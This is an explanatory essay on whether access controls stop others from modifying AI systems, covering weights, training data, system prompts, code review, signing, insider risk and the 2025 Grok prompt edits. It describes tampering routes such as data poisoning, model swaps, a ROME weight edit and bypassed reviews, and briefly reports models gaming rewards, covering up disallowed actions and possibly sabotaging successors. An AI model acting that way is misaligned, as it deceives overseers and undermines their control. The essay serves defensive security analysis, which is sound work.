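# Can restricting access to a powerful AI system's code and weights stop others from modifying it?

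## What would someone have to change to modify an AI system?

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is stored as a collection of computer files. Some hold programs, some hold the many numbers produced by training, and a few hold written instructions and settings. Anyone who can edit those files can change what the system does, including undoing whatever its makers did to keep it safe. One precaution is to let only a small group of people access the files. If the system is safe as built, can this restriction stop others from modifying it?

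The question assumes that the developer has already made the system safe, which is hard. Access restrictions only preserve the system as it stands, including any hidden flaws. Even if the developer got everything right, whether restrictions prevent modification depends on which part of the system someone edits and whose copy they edit.

### What determines the system's behaviour

Source code means the human-readable programs that train, run and surround the model. The training code feeds data to the model and repeatedly adjusts its numbers until its outputs score well by some rule. Engineers can edit this code like any other software. Changing a few lines, such as the rule that scores answers, makes the next model trained with the code behave differently, but doesn't affect models that have already finished training. Code is also small. A million lines of forty characters each take up about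 40 megabytes, roughly the size of a short phone video.

Training data is far bulkier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text that average around four characters each in English. That much text would fill well over 100 terabytes. Someone can modify training data by adding, deleting or rewriting documents. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights in 2026. Much training text comes from the public web, so an outsider can also tamper with it without access to the developer's systems, by planting material for the developer to collect (data poisoning).

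The weights are the numbers a model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number, and they take up 1.56 terabytes on disk (Simon Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 865 gigabytes (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). Both models use a little over half a byte per weight, and either Kimi K3 or V4-Pro would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

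The usual way to edit a model's weights is to train it further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version" of K3. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95%. An attacker could also alter the weights directly, by setting some to zero or adding random noise. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, rate this a lesser threat because it leaves obvious traces. Zeroed weights are easy to spot, and noise makes the model's error rate jump above that of its checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training). In a shorter essay, Banerjee adds the sensible caveat that developers in a hurry may never look. Both pieces present a swap as the greater concern. In a swap, someone trains a corrupted model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with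 its weights, which makes any protection on the original training data irrelevant.

Someone could also change the code that runs the finished model on the developer's servers. Faults in this code can change the outputs without changing the weights. In August 2025 the US developer Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, and its model Claude began occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this and two other problems solely to infrastructure bugs. A later fault was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which is software built around the model. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed the tool to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it clear that reasoning on every later turn as well, and Claude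 became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests. Both faults were accidents by people authorized to make the changes. Someone who introduced such a fault deliberately and tried to hide it would presumably have found those checks no harder to pass.

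The smallest part someone could change is the system prompt, the written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In February 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added a line to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Those ten words skewed Grok's answers on a political subject. Cofounder Igor Babuschkin admitted in posts quoted by Fortune (2025) that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Three months later Grok began bringing up South African racial politics with users across Musk's social network, and xAI again blamed an employee's change, which it called an "unauthorized modification", Newsday (2025) reported. xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, but it acknowledged in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the person who made the change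 had bypassed it.

Prompt edits can also do unintended damage. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that performance fell by 3% on one of them.

The last things someone could change are the tools, permissions and settings, which determine whether the model may search the web, run commands on a computer, send email or spend money, and how long it may think before it answers. An edit typically takes a line or two in a configuration file and doesn't alter the model itself. For example, it could let an agent execute commands that it could previously only suggest.

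Read literally, a rule restricting access to the code and weights doesn't cover the training data. It may not cover the prompt and permissions either, depending on whether the developer stores them with its code. A rule about weights is most likely to miss the parts that are easiest to edit.

### Why nobody can proofread the weights

A programmer can find out what a piece of code does by reading it. If a colleague changes the code, standard tools show the old lines next to the new ones, so a reviewer can decide whether to approve the change. Much of software security depends on being able to read and review code in this way.

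Unlike code, weights have no names or comments to explain them. A single weight is a number like 0.0137, and it affects the output only in combination with a vast number of others. By TechNode's figures, K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them each time it runs. Reading them all at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and teach the reader nothing about the model's behaviour. Comparing the weights before and after further training is not much better. It may show billions of tiny shifts without indicating whether the model now codes better or has acquired a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Banerjee and Aarne likewise point out that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas a change made through training data is mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

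The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for Anthropic's research on the insides of AI models, said in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally." A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding these networks and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

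Others are more hopeful that people can understand a network's neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one number. Researchers long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts in ways people could not untangle. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this belief came largely from misreading early evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one that had undergone further training) with the same neuron in the original, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours that the extra training had introduced.

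The method is real progress, but it needs a trustworthy original to compare against, and though it helps an auditor search, it can't certify that the auditor has found everything. Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", where developers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the people making an edit can't tell from the weights whether it worked, a reviewer who has to approve someone else's edit is in a worse position.

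A developer can easily check whether a file of weights has changed by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. Banerjee recommends comparing the weights in use against a reference hash at regular intervals. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. The check also can't detect changes made before the reference hash was calculated.

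### Four powers: reading, copying, changing and running

"Access" can refer to four separate abilities: reading a file's contents, copying the file and taking the copy elsewhere, changing the file that the system uses, and running the model by sending it inputs and receiving its outputs.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. People can reach the model only through a paid API, which passes their requests to the developer's servers and sends answers back (Leung, 2026). A customer can run the model all day but cannot see, download or alter its weights.

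Someone who can read an AI system's weights can often copy and change them too. On an ordinary computer, anyone who can read a whole file can save a duplicate. A machine that runs a model has to load the weights, so the machine's administrator may be able to copy them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power to train it can change that copy without anybody's approval.

### Confidentiality, integrity and the difference a copy makes

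Security specialists keep two goals apart here. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised reading or copying. Integrity is protection against unauthorised or secret changes. (The textbook list has a third, availability, which means keeping the service running.)

Confidentiality and integrity are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. An employee who replaces the weights on a company's servers violates their integrity without leaking anything. Users could read the instructions xAI gave Grok, so those prompts were not confidential, and this let outsiders quickly discover the February 2025 edit. After the May incident, xAI began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public can review every change. Openness can help protect the integrity of text that people can read, but it would do much less for weights, for the reasons above.

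Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention, and they point out that it has no equivalent of RAND's security levels, which grade how well a developer can protect its weights from theft. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also emphasises theft. It warns about weights that someone has "stolen or altered", but all six of its controls for the weights of deployed models cite model theft among the threats they address, and none cites a threat named for tampering. Some of those controls, such as limiting access by job role, would hinder both theft and tampering.

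Copying matters so much because it leaves the original unchanged. Suppose a thief copies a closed model's weights and trains the copy until it no longer refuses anything. The developer's own file still matches its hash and passes any other technical test of integrity, and customers notice nothing. But an altered version of the model now exists on hardware the developer has never seen.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can modify it without stealing anything. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, anyone could download and fine-tune it. Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Any provider with its own copy could retrain that copy overnight without affecting users of Moonshot's own service.

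### Who the "others" are

The people who might try to modify an AI system include outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, because they have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They also include terrorist groups, but expect them to manage only crude attacks, such as poisoning public data. They leave out ordinary criminals because they reason that corrupting a model is less profitable than stealing one. By the same reasoning, criminals should be included when the concern is theft.

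Employees don't need to break in to modify an AI system. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on the training process, the data and the weights, often with less scrutiny than their bosses. Executives can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who would investigate, so restricting access to a trusted few may concentrate power among executives.

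A developer that offers its model through other companies' platforms depends partly on those companies' staff and security. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms as well as its own service. Foreign governments could attack the developer's systems, and the developer's own government may have legal means of demanding access that passwords can't block.

AI models could also make the changes. Developers already use them to write code, and a model with aims of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they judged that models probably couldn't do this but might soon be able to. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. By December 2026, according to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Neither is the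 same as modifying a successor, but they require some of the same skills.

Discussions of access control often conflate whether each of these actors can change the developer's own system, the one its customers use, with whether they can obtain or build a version they are free to change. A developer might completely prevent the first but not the second, which Moonshot chose to allow. The harms also differ, because a corrupted original reaches everyone who trusts the developer, probably without their knowing, while a corrupted copy serves whoever holds it and may have no safeguards left.

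## How can a developer limit who changes the code and the weights?

To make its own copy of an AI system hard to alter, a developer can use controls that large software companies have used for years. Some limit who can access a file, and others require a second person or an automated system to check a change before it takes effect.

Suppose someone wants a developer's next model to write code with subtle security holes. They plan to alter one line in the program that scores the model's answers during training, so that insecure code scores slightly higher. The change has to get from an engineer's laptop to the model that customers use, and the developer has a chance to stop it at each stage.

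### The engineer's laptop

An outsider who wants to change the code or weights first needs an engineer's account. A common way to get one is to set up a fake login page that captures the engineer's password. A hardware security key, a small device that the engineer plugs in or taps when logging in, defeats most such attempts. It works only with the real site's address, so the attacker can't log in with the password alone.

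The outsider might instead trick the engineer into running malicious software. To prevent this, the developer can set its computers to run only programs on an approved list (an allowlist). Anthropic uses an allowlist on employees' devices, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) claims only that it helps to block "less sophisticated malware". A more capable attacker can use software already on the list, for example by hiding instructions in a file that an approved program will run.

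Other controls are meant to stop an attacker who already has the login details. In February 2026 Anthropic said that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, and that its sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. These controls block someone using stolen details on their own computer, but not someone who has taken over an engineer's laptop, because the requests then come from an approved device.

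The changes an attacker can make with a hijacked account depend on that account's permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each employee gets only the permissions their role requires, so a web designer's account can't touch the training code. Developers can also set time limits, so that engineers have no permanent access to sensitive systems and request it for an hour or a day when their work requires it. An attacker who hijacks an engineer's account at a random moment may then find little to change, though a patient one can wait for the next request. Neither measure hinders a dishonest engineer whose job includes working on the scoring code.

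### Code review

Engineers keep code in a repository, a store that records every change. They usually call the official version the main branch. If the developer protects that branch, an engineer can change it only by submitting a proposal for a colleague to review and approve. For sensitive files, the developer can require approval from a particular team, so the engineer can't just ask a friend in another department.

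Signed commits guard against impersonation. A commit is a saved set of changes, and the author's name on an ordinary commit is text that anyone can type. To sign a commit, the author's computer combines it with a secret number called the private key, and the repository can check that the result came from that key. But someone who controls the author's computer may also be able to use the key.

Code review stops a malicious change only if the reviewer notices it. A competent saboteur would make the change look like a small adjustment to how the program balances speed against thoroughness, and might include it in a 600-line cleanup. Reviewers also get used to approving changes. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before its coding agent can run them, and the company admits that this check seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It attributes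 the weakness to employees' low caution, since almost none of the commands turn out to be malicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with training tasks. Automated monitors flagged some tasks as faulty, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

The engineer could also add the bad line after getting approval. A careful developer cancels the approval whenever the proposal changes, but repeated reviews are tedious, and developers face pressure to speed them up. By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help re-review minor updates to approved changes, especially in less sensitive files. Finally, someone usually has the power to turn the rules off. Anthropic's list of remaining work at that time included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to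 our controls."

### The build

Once the line is in the main branch, a build turns the source code into a program that the training machines can run. An attacker who controls the build can change the program without touching the source, so reviewers see nothing wrong. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), gives the SolarWinds hack of 2020 as an example. Intruders hid malicious code in the update process for widely used network software, which opened backdoors into thousands of companies and the US government.

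A developer can build everything on a locked-down server that takes code only from the protected branch, and refuse to run programs built anywhere else. Google does this with Binary Authorization for Borg, a system it first developed to guard against insiders. Borg is the software that manages programs on Google's production machines. Before a program can run, several people must have approved its code, an approved build system must have produced it, and a tamper-evident record must identify all the source code that went into it. Each program's settings get similar protection. In 2021 Google published a general version, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which other companies can adopt one level at a time.

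These rules catch the bad line only if it skipped review. If a reviewer approved it, the build server will include it and sign the resulting program. It will do the same with malicious code in an outside library the program depends on, unless someone has checked the library.

### The training job

Training is harder to control than building software. Ordinary builds cost little and follow a script, but training, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting training is also expensive, many training libraries let staff load new data or code into a running job. An engineer with that permission could add the bad line to a live job and bypass both the review and the build.

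To close this route, the developer would have to restrict training jobs to signed programs and approved data, and require a second approval for changes made while a job is running. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider it ideal for each job to declare its inputs and outputs in advance and run in an isolated environment that blocks everything else. This arrangement works only if the organisation makes every team use it.

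Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests how far a developer can be from this ideal. The company discovered that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises) for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. It also rebuilt its review process and required repaired environments to pass a new certification before returning to training.

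Anthropic presents these as mistakes, and there is no sign of sabotage. But the bad line in the example is also a scoring rule, and it might not have stood out among so many faulty ones.

### The checkpoint store

A training job regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash. An attacker who can write to the checkpoint storage can replace the latest checkpoint, without changing any code, and wait for the job to restart from the corrupted one. The developer can prevent this by letting only the training job write to that storage, blocking overwrites, and signing each checkpoint as the job saves it. In 2024, Google's signing tool could sign checkpoints, but Google left the feature off by default because the files are huge and signing them adds delays.

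Some file formats for weights, including Python's pickle, can contain code that a computer runs when it opens the file, so someone who tampers with a checkpoint can attack the machine that loads it. Safetensors, a safer format, holds only the weights.

Old checkpoints also let a developer undo damage. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model and returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned two bad habits. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. An attacker's change may be harder to undo this way, because someone has to notice it and work out when it began.

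### The live service

The last stage is moving the finished model onto the servers that customers use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each deployment and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches an approved checkpoint. The same checks should cover prompts and settings. In May 2025, an xAI employee bypassed a review process and altered Grok's instructions without changing the weights.

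If the bad line has not been caught by this point, a comparison with the approved checkpoint will show a match, because that checkpoint is itself corrupted. Only tests of the model's behaviour could now catch the problem, and slightly insecure code is easy to mistake for ordinary bad code. Developers also need an emergency procedure for repairing outages at any hour. If that procedure skips the second approval, an attacker can try to use it too.

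Logs don't block anything and help only if someone reads them, but investigators need them to find out who did what when every other control has failed. An intruder with an administrator's powers will try to delete the evidence, so the developer should send its logs to a separate system where nobody can edit them. One option is write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the log for each deployment show who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave.

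### What the second person approves

Two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, can apply at several of these stages. Anthropic described its version for weights in May 2025. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical key and gives a reason, and another person must approve the request on the spot, so someone who has hijacked a single account can't get access. The permission expires automatically.

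If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over any given account, the chance of taking over two is 1 in 10,000, provided the attempts are independent. The protection is weaker in practice, partly because the same fake login page may fool both employees. The attacker may not need the second account, since a plausible request might persuade a busy colleague to approve the change. Two employees can also conspire, and a boss can pressure the person who approves.

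It also matters what the second person is approving. In a code review, they see the change itself. When they approve a colleague's request to work on the stored weights for an hour, they vouch for the colleague without seeing what happens. Nobody can read a change to the weights, but the colleague can still request a specific one, such as replacing the file that has one hash with a file that has another hash and came from a named training job. The system would then permit only that replacement, which leaves an intruder much less room than an open session.

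### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but anyone who can replace the file may be able to replace the reference hash too. A digital signature fixes this. The developer creates the signature from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker can alter the file and calculate a new hash, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

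The developer then has to protect the key. Hugging Face lets people sign the models they upload, but few do, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that looking after long-lived keys is too much trouble. In April 2025 Google, with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a free tool for signing models. It supports Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to the login of a person or program. Sigstore can use short-lived keys, so there is no old key to steal. It also lists signatures in a public log, where a developer could spot a signature it never made.

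A signature shows who approved a file but not how it was made. For that, a developer needs a provenance record, which is a signed statement of the code, data and systems used to make the model. The record can be trusted only if the training system itself generates it during training, in an environment that the engineer can't interfere with. Otherwise a dishonest engineer could make it up. In 2024, Google was adopting signed records for its models so that an insider could not overwrite the weights unnoticed. Its records of training data could list where the data came from, but could not yet show whether anyone had tampered with it.

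Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording training by storing some or all of the weights, adjustments, random seeds and data at every step, but concede that this would probably overwhelm the available storage. Saving only the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes per copy, would take 156,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. An auditor could instead repeat the training and compare the results, but Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, point out that randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get exactly the same weights twice. The developer also can't check a model against a reference hash during training, because the weights keep changing.

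Even a perfect record can't show that an approved model is a good one. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) acknowledges that a model with a valid signature and record can still come from a developer who means harm or has been deceived. After a reviewer approves the bad scoring line, every later signature is genuine and the provenance record accurately names the corrupted code. Once someone discovers the line, the developer can use the record to identify every model trained with it.

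### Swapping the model

Signatures work best against a model swap. Before loading a model file, the server calculates its hash and refuses to continue if the hash doesn't match the signed approval. This works even if the replacement contains a backdoor hidden too well for any test to find, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, with checks at each stage of development, the most promising defence against swaps. RAND emphasises theft but also recommends hashes and signatures against manipulation.

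The developer has to repeat the check each time someone transfers the file. Google lists three occasions: when someone uploads the model to a library, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for more training. If the developer checks only at the upload, an attacker can swap the file later. An attacker could also attack the checking program or the list of approved hashes, so both need at least as much protection as the weights.

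Even if a developer checks a file before loading it, an intruder on the server might later change the weights in memory or send customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic's *Previous goals* raises the possibility that very sophisticated attackers will modify its models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to check whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the internal traffic that carries its models' tokens. The signing had already caught one extremely rare and harmless glitch, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how the system would fare against someone trying to fool it.

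### Are direct edits easy to spot?

Some attackers would edit the model rather than replace it. Banerjee and Aarne's claim that direct edits to the weights leave obvious traces rests on two crude examples, zeroed weights and random noise. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security demonstrated a more precise edit.

Huynh and Hardouin used an algorithm called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. ROME treats part of the model as a lookup table in which a pattern that represents a subject retrieves facts about it. Given a subject and a new answer, ROME replaces one matrix of weights, *W*, with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *v* is a list of numbers that picks out the subject and *u* is a list that encodes the new answer. The model should retrieve roughly the same facts as before about other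 subjects. Huynh and Hardouin chose "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and Yuri Gagarin as the answer. The edited model gave the false answer and still answered another question correctly.

They then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. To show how the edited model might spread, they uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. After they admitted that the model was malicious, Hugging Face disabled the page.

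The 0.1% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a test about toxic language wouldn't be expected to detect a mistake about the moon landing. A single well-chosen history question would have exposed the edit, but a tester has to know which question to ask. Banerjee and Aarne rely on a jump in the model's overall error rate to reveal noise, and that check would probably miss an edit this narrow too. So their claim holds for crude edits, but is too broad if it covers all direct ones.

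A developer can detect tampering with its own model much more easily than someone who downloads a stranger's model, because the developer has the original to compare against. The edit changes the file's hash. If both files use the same format, comparing them would also show that only one matrix had changed. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-by-neuron comparison requires the original too.

PoisonGPT also changed only one fact in a model that was small even by the standards of 2023. It doesn't show that a similar edit could give a much larger model a complicated hidden aim, such as loyalty to a particular government. But many people who tamper with models don't need to hide the change, because they are modifying their own copy. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Ignorance* that changing the weights of openly published models can efficiently bring out harmful behaviour.

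### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic has described its controls in unusual detail. It announced more than 100 new controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and has since added to them or explained them further.

| | Described in May 2025 | Described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Hardware keys, least privilege, session time limits | Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts; fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights |
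| Laptops | Approved programs only, device authorisation | Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights |
| Code and builds | Extra reviews for some changes, signed commits, named owners for critical files, signature checks on builds using SLSA | Automated review of infrastructure code before it joins the official version |
| Weights | Two-party approval with a time limit, early limits on outgoing data | Prototype check that outputs come from specific weights |
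| Records | Central security logs with automated alerts | Plan for central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour |

Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have controls such as code review by several people, integrity checks and approval for deployments.

These descriptions come from Anthropic itself, and they show that the work is partly done. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published in 2023, argued that nobody should have persistent access to critical systems during development, training, hosting or deployment. In 2026, Anthropic was still reducing the number of accounts with persistent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This may simply reflect how much work such rules require. To tighten security that year, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security,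 reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

Google's published account addresses the same problem in software, through its review, build and signing rules. The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also cover weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies address it, more than the number that set conditions for halting development. That count doesn't measure how well any company protects its weights.

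Anthropic designed the controls it announced in 2025 mainly to stop people from stealing weights. It did not require them to withstand "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Its February 2026 report kept this exclusion and said that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

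## Can the small group with access be trusted?

Somebody has to be able to change an AI system, if only to repair it, so every access rule leaves some people who could misuse their access. Keeping this group small lowers the chance that it includes someone who is dishonest or whose account an attacker has taken over. How much a smaller group helps depends on how its members might fail.

### The arithmetic of group size

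Suppose *n* people have access. Each has the same probability *p* of becoming a danger in a given year, either by turning against the developer or by losing an account to an attacker, and one person's failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One bad member is no longer enough if every sensitive change needs a second person's approval, a rule that Anthropic compares to a vault that two people must open with two keys. The chance that exactly one person fails is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting that from the first formula gives the chance that at least two do:

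1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With *p* at 1%, the results are:

| People with access | At least one fails in a year | At least two fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Cutting the group from 100 people to ten makes a single failure six to seven times less likely and a double failure about 60 times less likely. A small group and a second approval therefore work much better together than either does alone.

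The 1% rate is only an illustration. It might be much lower at a developer that vets its staff well, or higher at one that foreign spies are targeting. At 0.1%, a group of 100 has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure and a 0.46% chance of at least two, almost the same as ten people at 1%. Making each person ten times less likely to fail therefore reduces the risk about as much as cutting the group from 100 to ten. The risk also builds up over time. Ten people at 1% a year have an almost 40% chance of at least one failure within five years.

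The right-hand column overstates the risk in one respect, because two dishonest employees still have to find each other, and anyone who approaches the wrong colleague risks exposure. If a computer picks the approver at random, a dishonest employee with one accomplice among 99 colleagues has about a 1% chance of getting the accomplice.

### When one failure leads to another

The bigger problem is assuming that people fail independently. One fake login page can fool several of them, and a shared manager could order one to request a change and another to approve it.

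Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an event like this, which gives an attacker two accounts at once. For a group of ten, the chance of at least two failures rises from 0.43% to 2.4%. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, so removing a few people won't help much if the rest still report to the same manager.

Careless approval is just as damaging. If approvers accept three requests in ten without reading them properly, a dishonest member has a 30% chance of success at the first attempt and needs no accomplice. In a group of ten, that alone gives a yearly risk of about 2.9%, nearly seven times the figure in the table. Someone who can try ten different changes will almost certainly get one approved, unless a refusal prompts the developer to investigate.

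Finally, *p* may rise as *n* falls, because a foreign intelligence agency can study 10 people far more closely than 100. But each person's yearly risk would have to rise from 1% to 9.6% to bring the chance of at least one failure back to 63%, the figure for 100 people. So a smaller group is probably still safer from this kind of attack, though the benefit is smaller than in the table.

### The two changes to Grok

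By xAI's account, its own staff made both of the unapproved changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

In February, users of Musk's social network X spotted the new line about Musk and Donald Trump. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved, that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was "working as it should." But eWeek reported that Babuschkin acknowledged xAI's code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI had relied on people outside the company to catch it.

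The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's replies to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok whether it was true, and the reply was about attacks on white farmers. Newsday reported that Grok's answers to different people made nearly identical points, which convinced Golbeck that someone had hard-coded them. xAI published an explanation of the replies almost two days after they began.

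Besides publishing Grok's prompts, xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, according to its statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI did not say who had made the change. Grok had echoed opinions that Musk often posts, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with its answers. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered this one. But from outside the company, a rogue employee looks much the same as an employee who is following instructions.

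Grok later generated text questioning the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May change was responsible. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending the politically correct, but Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison urged it to automate publication.

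The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reported that xAI was still regularly releasing the full system prompts for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. But outsiders have no comparable way to check whether xAI's employees can still get around its internal review.

Grok's users caught the February change because they could read it, and the May change because it made Grok behave absurdly. If an employee changed a model's weights so that it wrote slightly less secure code, the public would not be able to read the change or see any absurd behavior.

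### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

A developer most needs protection from the people who can reach its weights, but Anthropic's main security standard doesn't cover these "sophisticated insiders". A footnote to Anthropic's May 2025 policy contrasts them with "basic" insiders, who can't get even temporary access to systems that process the weights.

The definition of a sophisticated insider depends only on access, not skill, so it includes every member of the trusted group, even careless ones. Anthropic promised "robust controls" only against employees outside that group.

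Before 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On that date, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic protected under this standard.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The standard was partly meant to stop people from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal a model added little risk. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic worried mainly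 about sabotage by the models themselves.

The argument about weapons doesn't account for how far a single theft can spread. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model. The argument also doesn't cover an employee who alters the original model, which would affect all its users without any theft.

The definition became the subject of a public argument in November 2025, when a critic wrote on an internet forum that Anthropic's policy promised more than the company could deliver. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but its weights ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, under a new deal, Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the critic argued, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights, which would put Anthropic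 in breach of its own policy. The critic considered such a theft unlikely and did not call the arrangement reckless.

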